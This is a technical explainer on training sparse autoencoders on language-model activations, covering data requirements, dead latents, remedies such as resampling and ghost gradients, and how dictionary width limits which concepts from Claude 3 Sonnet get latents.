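# Sparse autoencoders for interpretability: data requirements, dataset dependence and dead latents

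## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and what a dead latent is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger model, usually a language model, to split those activations into parts that a person can interpret. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training takes a lot of data and computation. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text to train each of the more than 400 SAEs they released for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. The dictionary depends on the training text, and some of its entries may never activate on any input. Researchers call these dead latents, and in bad cases they make up most of the dictionary.

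### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. Most language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Researchers train many SAEs on the residual stream and others on the outputs of a single layer's components.

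Interpreting an activation vector one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's study of a one-layer transformer, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A possible cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in Arabic script. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Their overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present at once.

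Undoing superposition means working out from a short vector which of many features are present and how strongly. This problem has more unknowns than equations, so it has no unique answer unless nearly all the unknowns are known to be zero. That is a reasonable assumption about text. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence contains very few. The dictionary is therefore overcomplete (it has more directions than dimensions) and sparse (only a few directions are in use at a time).

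Exact recovery of such a sparse code is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. An SAE only approximates it, in a single pass that takes little compute. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over stronger iterative methods partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot read out. They left open whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

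### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers, and a dictionary of $n$ entries with $n > d$, the standard version computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $f$ holds the values of the $n$ latents. Each latent has an encoder direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which detects something in the activation, and a decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent's value before ReLU is its pre-activation. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a latent fires when its value after ReLU is above zero. Many papers also call latents "features", but Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for something the SAE learned and "feature" for something the language model is supposed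 to contain.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values times a constant $\lambda$. The decoder directions have length one. Without that rule, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out, the penalty would be easy to escape: the latents could become arbitrarily small while the decoder directions grew to compensate.

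A small example is a sparse autoencoder with two input dimensions and three latents. Its decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), its encoder directions are the same, and all its biases are zero. For the activation $x = (3, 4)$, the pre-activations are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. All three are positive, so all three latents fire, and the reconstruction is (3, 0) + (0, 4) + (3, 4) = (6, 8). This is twice the input, so the squared error is 3² + 4² = 25.

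The latent values (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild $x$ exactly, with L1 sums of 7 and 5. The penalty is therefore lower for the description that uses one latent, and training can reach it by, for example, lowering the encoder biases of the other two. But an L1 penalty also pulls every value towards zero, including the ones that ought to be large, an effect called shrinkage. With $\lambda = 1$, the exact answer (0, 0, 5) has a loss of 5, while (0, 0, 4.5) has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5, for a lower loss of 4.75.

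Later designs avoid it by separating the choice of which latents fire from the size of their values. Gao and colleagues' TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty. With $k = 1$, the example above gives (0, 0, 5) and a perfect reconstruction. Every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated it is, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the $k \times B$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so the number of latents can vary from token to token.

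In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta$. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged and anything below it becomes zero, so a threshold of 4.5 on all three latents would also produce (0, 0, 5). *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains these SAEs with a penalty on the number of latents that fire, not on how strongly they fire. That number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one from a straight-through estimator.

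### From text to training examples

The language model's weights stay frozen while the SAE is trained. Researchers run text through the model, record the activation vector at one chosen layer for each token, and train the SAE on those vectors without labels. Each token gives one training example, so papers measure SAE training in tokens. Each layer normally needs its own SAE.

Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and have related activations, so researchers shuffle the activations before training. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million stretches of text and shuffled them together, so that every batch drew on many sources. They also found it important not to repeat data. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) shuffled on a smaller scale for *SAEBench*, a benchmark with more than 200 SAEs. They sampled at random from a buffer of 250,000 activations, refilling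 it whenever it was half empty, and trained each SAE on 500 million tokens.

Lieberum and colleagues instead saved the activations to disk, shuffled in buckets of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much but did not check. Storing activations for 8 billion tokens at one location in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model took about 100 tebibytes. Storing them for every location in that model and the 2-billion-parameter version took about 17 pebibytes. This was still typically at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the language model for each new SAE.

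### Measuring the result

Three numbers recur in almost every SAE paper. L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. An SAE that always outputs the average scores zero.

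Loss recovered measures whether the reconstruction preserves what the language model needs. Researchers put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, let the model carry on, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Karvonen and colleagues write the score as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero.

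Setting the residual stream to zero damages the model so much, and makes $H_0$ so high, that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Loss recovered figures in the high nineties are therefore weak evidence that an SAE's reconstructions are good.

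An SAE could score well on all three numbers and still reveal nothing about the model's structure. With unlimited latents and only one active at a time, it could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for each possible input.

### Why a silent latent stays silent

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes. For the encoder direction $w_i$ of latent $i$, with pre-activation $z_i$ and value $f_i$, the chain rule gives

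$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} \cdot \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i} \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}).$$

If the latent does not fire, a small change to $z_i$ leaves $f_i$ at zero, so the middle factor is zero and so is the whole product. The gradient for the decoder direction is also zero, because it is proportional to $f_i$.

A latent gets zero gradient from any token on which it does not fire. This is harmless on a single token, since nearly all latents are inactive on nearly all tokens. But if a latent never fires, its weights never change, so it cannot become useful. This also partly explains why training needs so much data. A latent that tracks a property found in one token per million gets only about 4,000 useful examples from 4 billion tokens.

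*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a latent can be dead. In the first, the pre-activation is negative on every input, so ReLU always returns zero. Suppose all activations in the small example above had two positive coordinates, like (3, 4). A latent with encoder direction (−1, 0) and no bias would then never fire. In the second, which occurs in TopK SAEs, the pre-activation is positive but never among the $k$ largest. If $k = 1$ and every activation lies close to the direction (0.6, 0.8), the latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1) always rank behind the third latent and never fire, even though both match the input fairly well.

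A dead latent can still revive if something else changes. The shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ may shift during training and lift a negative pre-activation above zero, or the activations of live latents may shrink and let a lower-ranked one into the top $k$. Neither is guaranteed to happen in a reasonable time, so researchers often intervene. They use either resampling, which resets dead latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, or AuxK, an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. If 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 32,000 stay dead, the dictionary can represent at most 9,600 concepts, and the compute spent on the dead latents is wasted.

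### What counts as dead

Strictly, a dead latent is one that never fires on any input. Nobody can check every input, so in practice researchers call a latent dead if it does not fire over a chosen amount of data, and that amount varies between papers.

Under the most common rule, a latent is dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues took this rule from earlier work at Anthropic, and it was still in use in November 2026, when *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reported at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. Bricken and colleagues set the threshold at 12,500 training steps without firing, or about 102 million activation vectors at their batch size of 8,192. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 steps for its GPT-2 runs and 1,000 for its Mistral runs.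 Simon and colleagues call a latent dead during training after 256,000 examples without firing, and in the final evaluation if it fires on none of 100,000 held-out examples. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts dead latents across a million samples.

These choices matter most for rare latents. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, it stays silent over $N$ tokens with probability $(1-p)^N$, or roughly $e^{-pN}$. For a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens, the rules above give very different verdicts:

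| Stretch of data | Who uses it | Chance that the latent counts as dead |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 held-out examples | Simon and colleagues, evaluation | 99% |
| 256,000 training examples | Simon and colleagues, training | 97% |
| 1 million samples | *SynthSAEBench* | 90% |
| 10 million tokens | Gao and colleagues | 37% |
| about 102 million activation vectors | Bricken and colleagues | under 0.01% |

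Topics are spread less evenly in real text than this calculation assumes. A rare topic may fill one document and be absent from the next thousand, so a latent is more likely to go a long time without activating than the table suggests.

In *SynthSAEBench*, some latents counted as dead still fired occasionally, but too rarely to register in the counting window. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired on about one token in 10 million and almost never had an interpretable meaning. They considered these latents effectively dead, though a simple count would treat them as alive.

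Some evidence suggests that a short check can be enough. Simon and colleagues found that their death rates levelled off by about 100,000 examples across language, vision, protein and genomic models. Most latents that had not fired by then apparently did not fire later. But their dictionaries had 8,192 entries by default, and the result may not carry over to dictionaries with millions of entries, because Bricken and colleagues saw rarer latents appear as they widened theirs.

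Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the kind of data it is tested on as well as the amount. One of the latents in the one-layer transformer study responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. If it were tested on English court rulings, it would almost certainly count as dead. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), on SAEs for medical search, uses the most thorough test and counts a latent as dead only if it never fires anywhere in the training corpus or the training queries. By that standard, 29% of the latents in a 9,216-latent dictionary for Gemini text embeddings were dead when 64 could fire at a time, and 4% when 256 could. Even a latent that is dead by this standard might still respond to other kinds of text.

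Death rates also matter when reading interpretability scores, which usually leave out dead latents. In the common automated method, a language model is given texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description of the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict which new texts will make the latent fire, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. A latent that never fires has no texts to describe, so Karvonen and colleagues score a sample of 1,000 latents that are not dead, using activations from 2 million tokens. An SAE with 90% of its latents dead could therefore score as well as one with no dead latents.

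## A one-layer transformer: eight billion activations and the first remedy for dead latents

Anthropic published its study of a one-layer transformer in October 2023. Bricken and colleagues chose such a small model because it probably contains fewer features than a large one, so a modest dictionary might cover them all. The model has one attention block and one MLP block, a layer of 512 neurons that processes each token separately. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. This is far more than a model of this size needs, but they hoped the extra training would produce cleaner representations.

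The SAEs took the values of the 512 neurons as input. The team collected 10 billion of these activation vectors from the Pile and used just over 8 billion of them in a million training steps. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072.

Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million, together about 11% of the dictionary. The rest were much easier to interpret than neurons. One author scored a sample of both on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant he could not even guess what a neuron represented. This dictionary recovered 79% of the loss and the largest one 94.5%, though the team considered these percentages overestimates.

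### Why the team chose sparse autoencoders

The team had first tried to build models without superposition by training transformers in which very few neurons fire at once. Even when only one neuron fired at a time, individual neurons responded to unrelated things.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token, and a single neuron that either fires or does not. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and must guess among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the neuron that fires on two features.

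The remaining methods decompose a model after it has been trained. The team tried several classical dictionary learning algorithms, which search for the best sparse code for each example, but had significant trouble with overfitting, where the dictionary fits the examples it was built from better than new ones. The usual fix is more data. An SAE can handle billions of examples, whereas a separate search for each one would take a great deal of compute.

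### The evidence for more data

Bricken and colleagues report that training on more data made the latents subjectively "sharper" and more interpretable, so they settled on 8 billion examples. This is weak evidence because it rests on researchers' judgments from inspecting the latents. The team had looked for a single metric to show whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory. One candidate, based on the total information in the SAE and its codes, did not generally track interpretability. They also say that only intuition and anecdote support their changes to the standard autoencoder, because they made the changes at different times and did not test each one rigorously.

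They used the large dataset to try to recover rare features, which give an SAE few examples to learn from. Wider dictionaries did contain rarer latents, so the smaller ones had not captured all of the model's features. But those runs varied the width of the dictionary and not the amount of data, so they don't show that finding the remaining features takes 8 billion examples.

The team reports that training for too many steps also seemed to increase the number of dead latents, as did too high a learning rate, too small a batch, and redundant data, either from repeated passes or from too many tokens of the same text. The extra steps tended to kill latents that fired extremely rarely and had no clear meaning, so a rising number of dead latents was not always a bad sign. The team preferred to count the latents that fired more often, almost all of which were interpretable.

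Bricken and colleagues expected the cost of training an SAE to grow quickly. An SAE with 100 latents per neuron, on an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. If many features were rare, it might also need a substantial fraction of the model's training text. They thought training the SAE could cost more than training the model.

### Resampling step by step

Resampling, the team's remedy for dead latents, gives them new weights that are sure to respond to something:

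1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be picked.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length one, and make it the latent's new decoder direction.
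5. Point the encoder direction the same way, with a length of 0.2 times the average for live latents, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear what the optimizer has stored about the changed weights. The optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients, and the old averages belong to the latent's previous weights.

Squaring the loss in step 3 assigns most new latents to the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst. The short encoder vector in step 5 makes a new latent fire only weakly at first, and only on inputs similar to the one it came from, so that it disturbs the rest of the SAE as little as possible.

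All four rounds fall in the first tenth of training, so the SAE had another 900,000 steps, or more than 7 billion examples, to adjust after the last one.

Compared with leaving dead latents alone or giving them fresh random weights, resampling gave a lower loss and more latents that were probably interpretable. But each round caused a sudden jump in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

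### Open replications

Bricken and colleagues published outside researchers' comments with their study, including Neel Nanda's replication on a different one-layer model. Many of Nanda's latents were interpretable, and none were dead. However, about 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these seemed to have no meaning. Their encoder directions were nearly identical, so a single input could activate 95% of them, but their decoder directions had little in common. A second SAE with a different random seed produced a similar cluster with almost the same encoder direction. When Nanda blocked that direction during training, a new cluster formed around another one. Nanda had reset inactive latents with fresh random weights, which may be why the cluster was so much larger than Anthropic's.

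The February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research notes, later explained the shared direction. These latents put nearly all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts a fixed bias from every input, so the encoder receives a steady nonzero value at each of these neurons. A weight of the opposite sign therefore acts like a negative bias and suppresses the latent.

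The team hypothesizes that such a latent never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever it fires, the gradient pushes it to fire less, and its weights on all the other neurons shrink towards zero. If so, the cluster is a by-product of the L1 penalty, which kills latents before they learn to represent something useful.

The wider open dictionaries fared worse. An early public release covered all six layers of a small language model called Pythia-70M. Its makers followed Anthropic's method, including resampling, but used about 800 million tokens, a tenth of the 2023 amount. They trained one set of dictionaries with 8,192 latents and another with 32,768:

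| Layer | Alive, of 8,192 | Alive, of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 58.7% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 58.8% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 13.0% |

In five of the six layers, the dictionary that was four times as wide ended up with fewer live latents in absolute terms. In layer 2, for example, it had about 3,900, compared with 4,800 in the narrower one. The researchers had also tripled the L1 penalty for the wide set, which they thought was the main mistake. Even so, the live latents in the wide set looked somewhat more interpretable to them.

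The narrow set had its own problem, a group of latents that fired far too often. The researchers suspected, with very low confidence, that the last round of resampling, at step 90,000 of 100,000, left the new latents too little time to become selective. They also found that Adam killed many latents in the first few steps, before its running averages had settled, which they fixed by raising the learning rate gradually at the start.

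### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic also reported that resampling did not scale well. Even with resampling, the share of dead latents grew with the size of the SAE and could easily pass 50% in very large ones. Anthropic proposed replacing resampling with ghost gradients, which give dead latents a training signal at every step instead of only at a few scheduled resets.

The method treats a latent as dead once it has gone 2 million tokens without firing. For each input, the SAE first computes its normal reconstruction and the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$, the part it failed to capture. It then runs a second time with only the dead latents, replacing ReLU with an exponential. If $g$ is the output of this second pass, the extra loss is

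$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\|r - \tilde{g}\|_2^2, \qquad \tilde{g} = \frac{\|r\|}{2\|g\|}\,g.$$

The scaling makes $\tilde{g}$ half as long as the residual, and $c$ makes the extra loss equal in size to the normal reconstruction loss. Both scaling factors are treated as constants in the gradient computation.

The exponential matters because, unlike ReLU, it is never flat. At a pre-activation of −2, its value and slope are both about 0.14. Because $\tilde{g}$ is too short to match the residual, the gradient tends to push the dead latents' pre-activations up. The dead latents move towards directions that the live ones miss, until they fire by themselves.

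In the first tests of ghost gradients, very few latents, and often none, were dead at the end of training. The method roughly doubled the compute needed to train an SAE of a given size, so it saved compute only when more than about half the latents would otherwise have died. If half the latents in a large SAE are dead, an SAE half its size trained with ghost gradients has as many live latents for about the same compute.

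By February, Anthropic had found a bug in its ghost gradients code that marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the results slightly worse. Ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the original method did worse than resampling. Its extra loss is as large as the main loss even if only a handful of latents are dead. Multiplying the extra loss by the share of latents that were dead made the method competitive, but the team kept resampling as its default.

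Another group released SAEs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 small and at first credited ghost gradients for their low death rates. But its code applied the exponential after ReLU instead of in place of it. This always gives 1 for a negative pre-activation, so the dead latents' encoders got no gradient. The group had also halved the dictionary to about 25,000 latents, and its lead author concluded that the smaller size explained the low death rates in the later layers. A corrected version of ghost gradients did reduce the number of dead latents.

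In March 2024, Anthropic reported that several of its earlier improvements to training no longer helped after other changes and bug fixes. In April, it dropped both resampling and ghost gradients because its revised method left fewer than 1% of latents dead at the end of training under the 10-million-token rule.

The new method no longer forces decoder directions to have length one. Its sparsity penalty is

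$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \,\|d_i\|_2,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The penalty now takes the length into account, so there is no need to fix it. Anthropic considered this the most important change. Each encoder direction also starts out equal to its decoder direction, and $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first 5% of training. The slow start fits the February explanation, since it gives latents time to find a useful direction before the penalty can kill them. But Anthropic did not test every change separately, so it is not clear which of them kept the latents alive.

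These runs also used much less data. Anthropic's examples had 131,072 latents and were trained for 200,000 steps of 4,096 vectors each, or about 820 million vectors. On a one-layer transformer, one of them recovered 96.4% of the loss, compared with 94.5% for the 2023 dictionary of the same size, which was trained on ten times as many vectors. The comparison is rough because the penalties differed, but it suggests that a better training method can make up for much less data.

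Anthropic later stopped using both resampling and ghost gradients, but some researchers still resample dead latents. The AuxK loss in Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs is a variant of ghost gradients.

### Resampling and training collapse

Resampling alone may not be enough to fix dead latents. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, resampled dead latents every 12,500 steps. They used gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. In an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on MLP outputs from Pythia-1B, about 74% of latents were still dead at an L0 of 64. The training data may have contributed, since each SAE saw about 58 million examples in two passes over the same 29 million, and Bricken and colleagues had linked repeated data to dead latents.

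The new design lets a latent take negative as well as positive values, so one latent can cover both ends of a direction. A latent fires when its gate value is above one learned threshold or below another, and is zero in between. At the same width and L0, only 0.8% of its latents were dead on the Pythia-1B outputs.

Training often collapsed on the residual stream of a second model, SmolLM3-3B. Of the 24 runs at full width, which covered eight sparsity settings with three seeds each, 17 failed. The worst had an explained variance of −4.3, so its reconstructions were much worse than always outputting the average activation vector.

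To find the cause, Wieciech and colleagues checked the records of every run at this site, including abandoned pilots. The thresholds stay frozen for the first 80,000 steps, and in the failed runs collapse typically began within about 8 steps of unfreezing them. Twelve new runs with different freezing periods and a weaker auxiliary loss all collapsed too, which ruled out both settings as the cause. Halving the width did not prevent collapse either.

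The stable and unstable runs differed in how they resampled latents. In the unstable runs, a resampled latent got new weights but kept the thresholds it had learned for a different direction. When resampling also reset the thresholds, no run collapsed, including 48 half-width runs that went to the full 450,000 steps. The 2023 procedure took a similar precaution by resetting the encoder bias and the optimizer's averages along with the weights.

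The evidence is weaker at full width. Four of the 16 runs with threshold resets still got noticeably worse late in training, and their records stop at or before the halfway point. The problem also seems to depend on the site. At the other five sites where Wieciech and colleagues trained these SAEs, training was stable even when resampled latents kept their old thresholds.

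## Claude 3 Sonnet: how often a concept must appear to get a latent

Anthropic's one-layer study left open whether SAEs would work on a full-sized commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Anthropic published the paper on its website in May 2024 and posted it to arXiv in May 2026.

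The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Many latents were interpretable, and some were quite abstract. One fired on mistakes in Python, C and Scheme code but not on typos in English prose. However, many concepts that Sonnet can discuss had no latent of their own, and most of these rarely appeared in the training text.

### Training data and compute budget

All three SAEs were trained on residual stream activations from halfway through the model. Templeton and colleagues expected to find abstract features there, and residual stream vectors have fewer dimensions than those inside an MLP layer, so training takes less compute.

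The SAE's training text resembled parts of Sonnet's pretraining data and included no images and none of the chat-formatted text that Anthropic uses to fine-tune its models. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge still fired on pictures of the bridge and on the opening of its Wikipedia article in several languages. A latent can therefore respond to kinds of input that were missing from the SAE's training data, at least when that data covers the concept in some form.

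Each SAE saw its data only once, so the number of training steps determined how much text it needed. Training compute is proportional to the number of steps times the number of latents. To choose how to balance the two, Templeton and colleagues ran many combinations and looked for the lowest loss at each level of compute. As compute increased, the lowest loss fell as a power law, a regular curve that can be extended to larger amounts of compute. They used this analysis to choose the number of steps for the largest SAE.

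As the budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so the recommended dictionary had less training data per latent. This split minimises the loss, but it may not be the best one for finding rare concepts or avoiding dead latents. Templeton and colleagues used the loss because they had no better measure of a dictionary's quality. They found that a low loss tended to go with interpretable latents and fewer dead ones, but they had little confidence that it was the best target.

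Fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token in each SAE, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Under the 10-million-token rule, about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The same training method had left fewer than 1% dead in Anthropic's April runs, but that result did not hold at these widths. The largest dictionary had roughly 12 million live latents, only about four times as many as the middle one, although it was eight times as wide.

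### The completeness test

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a dictionary had a latent for a given concept by giving Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording which latents fired on the last token. They had Sonnet explain each of the five that fired most strongly, using the texts that activated it. A human rater then decided whether any explanation identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. For Feynman, the explanation "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass, but it would fail without the mention of Feynman.

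Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32. Templeton and colleagues therefore concluded that Sonnet probably has many more features than they had found.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be represented by a latent for large non-capital cities together with one for places in New York state. Sonnet might also represent some boroughs as combinations of features, in which case a wider dictionary would have no single direction to find. The test can also miss a latent that ranks below fifth or that Sonnet explains badly.

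### Frequency and the number of live latents

For a larger test, Templeton and colleagues used chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They picked concepts with unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies. They estimated each frequency by counting how often the name appeared, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the SAE training data. This estimate is rough because it counts "lead" the verb as lead the metal and misses any name followed by a comma or full stop.

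Chemical elements that appeared often in the text almost always had latents, while those that appeared rarely or never did not. In all four categories, the probability that a concept had a latent rose with its frequency along an S-shaped curve, and wider dictionaries included rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly overlapped.

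The table shows what this rule implies. The last column gives the number of times a concept at each row's frequency would appear in 8 billion tokens, the amount used in the one-layer study.

| Latents | Dead | Live | Even chance of a latent at about | Mentions in 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens | 7,800 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 2,900 |
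| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 12 million tokens | 680 |

A concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would appear about 80 times in 8 billion. By the same rule, it would need a dictionary with about 100 million live latents, more than eight times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary had.

It is unclear whether eighty examples are enough to learn a latent, because the study reports how the loss depended on the amount of training data but not how the coverage of concepts did. A lack of examples probably does not fully explain why dictionaries miss concepts. With 8 billion tokens, the smallest dictionary would miss about half of the concepts that appear 7,800 times, while the largest would have latents for most of them. The number of live latents therefore seems to limit coverage even when examples are plentiful.

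Templeton and colleagues suggest a connection with Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common item is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If dictionaries cover concepts roughly in order of frequency, a dictionary with ten times as many live latents would cover concepts ten times as rare.

This test cannot show whether rare concepts are less likely to get a latent because Sonnet represents them less distinctly or because they appear too rarely in the SAE's training text. That text was very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other.

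The same pattern may occur with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for latents that matched labelled features of birds in photographs. For purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved through the matched latents showed the feature. The paper attributes this to the very small number of photographs with purple underparts, but this is a single example.

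### Why the loss favours common concepts

The training loss is an average over tokens, so a concept contributes to it in proportion to how often it appears. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this into a simple model of how an SAE divides its latents among features. If feature $i$ appears on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and gets $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

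$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i),$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on a token that contains the feature.

In the simplest case, a feature is either present at full strength or absent. Without a latent for the feature, each appearance adds 1 to the loss. With one, the SAE reconstructs the feature perfectly, and each appearance adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The latent therefore reduces the average loss per token by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which the feature appears. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this reduction adds up to 0.9 per million tokens for a feature that appears once in a million tokens, and 0.009 for one that appears once in 100 million.

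To get the lowest loss from $N$ latents, an SAE should therefore assign them to the $N$ most common features, regardless of how important those features are to researchers. A latent for a feature related to deception reduces the loss as much as one for a minor football club if the two features are equally rare and equally strong in the activations.

This model assumes that features are perpendicular and that each latent responds to only one of them, neither of which is quite true of real SAEs. It also assumes that one latent is enough for each feature, but some features may be manifolds, whose values vary continuously over several dimensions, like points around a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a manifold that appears often with more and more latents, each responding to a smaller part of it.

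Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold of this kind. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of its latents went to the manifold. They do not know whether this happens in real models. In some of their toy experiments, where the strength of the feature also varied, adding latents to the manifold soon stopped helping, so the problem did not arise.

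Some of the extra latents in the larger Sonnet dictionaries represent finer versions of common concepts. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts that have none in the smallest, including a group for earthquakes.

Rare features also take longer to learn, because their latents get few updates. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rescales the updates to compensate. The method also replaces the encoder with a repeated search for the best combination of latents.

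On Gemma 2 2B, with about 524,000 latents, their method matched Google DeepMind's SAEs on a test of how well latents detect known concepts, using about 6 million training tokens instead of 8 billion. Ordinary SAEs therefore use their data very inefficiently, at least by this measure. But a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would most likely be missing from a sample of 6 million, and no training method can learn a concept from data that doesn't contain it.

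### How width, data and dead latents interact

If all 34 million latents had stayed alive and the rule still held, the largest dictionary would have had an even chance of having a latent for a concept that appears once in 34 million tokens. Because of the dead latents, a concept had to be almost three times as common, appearing once in 12 million tokens, to have the same chance.

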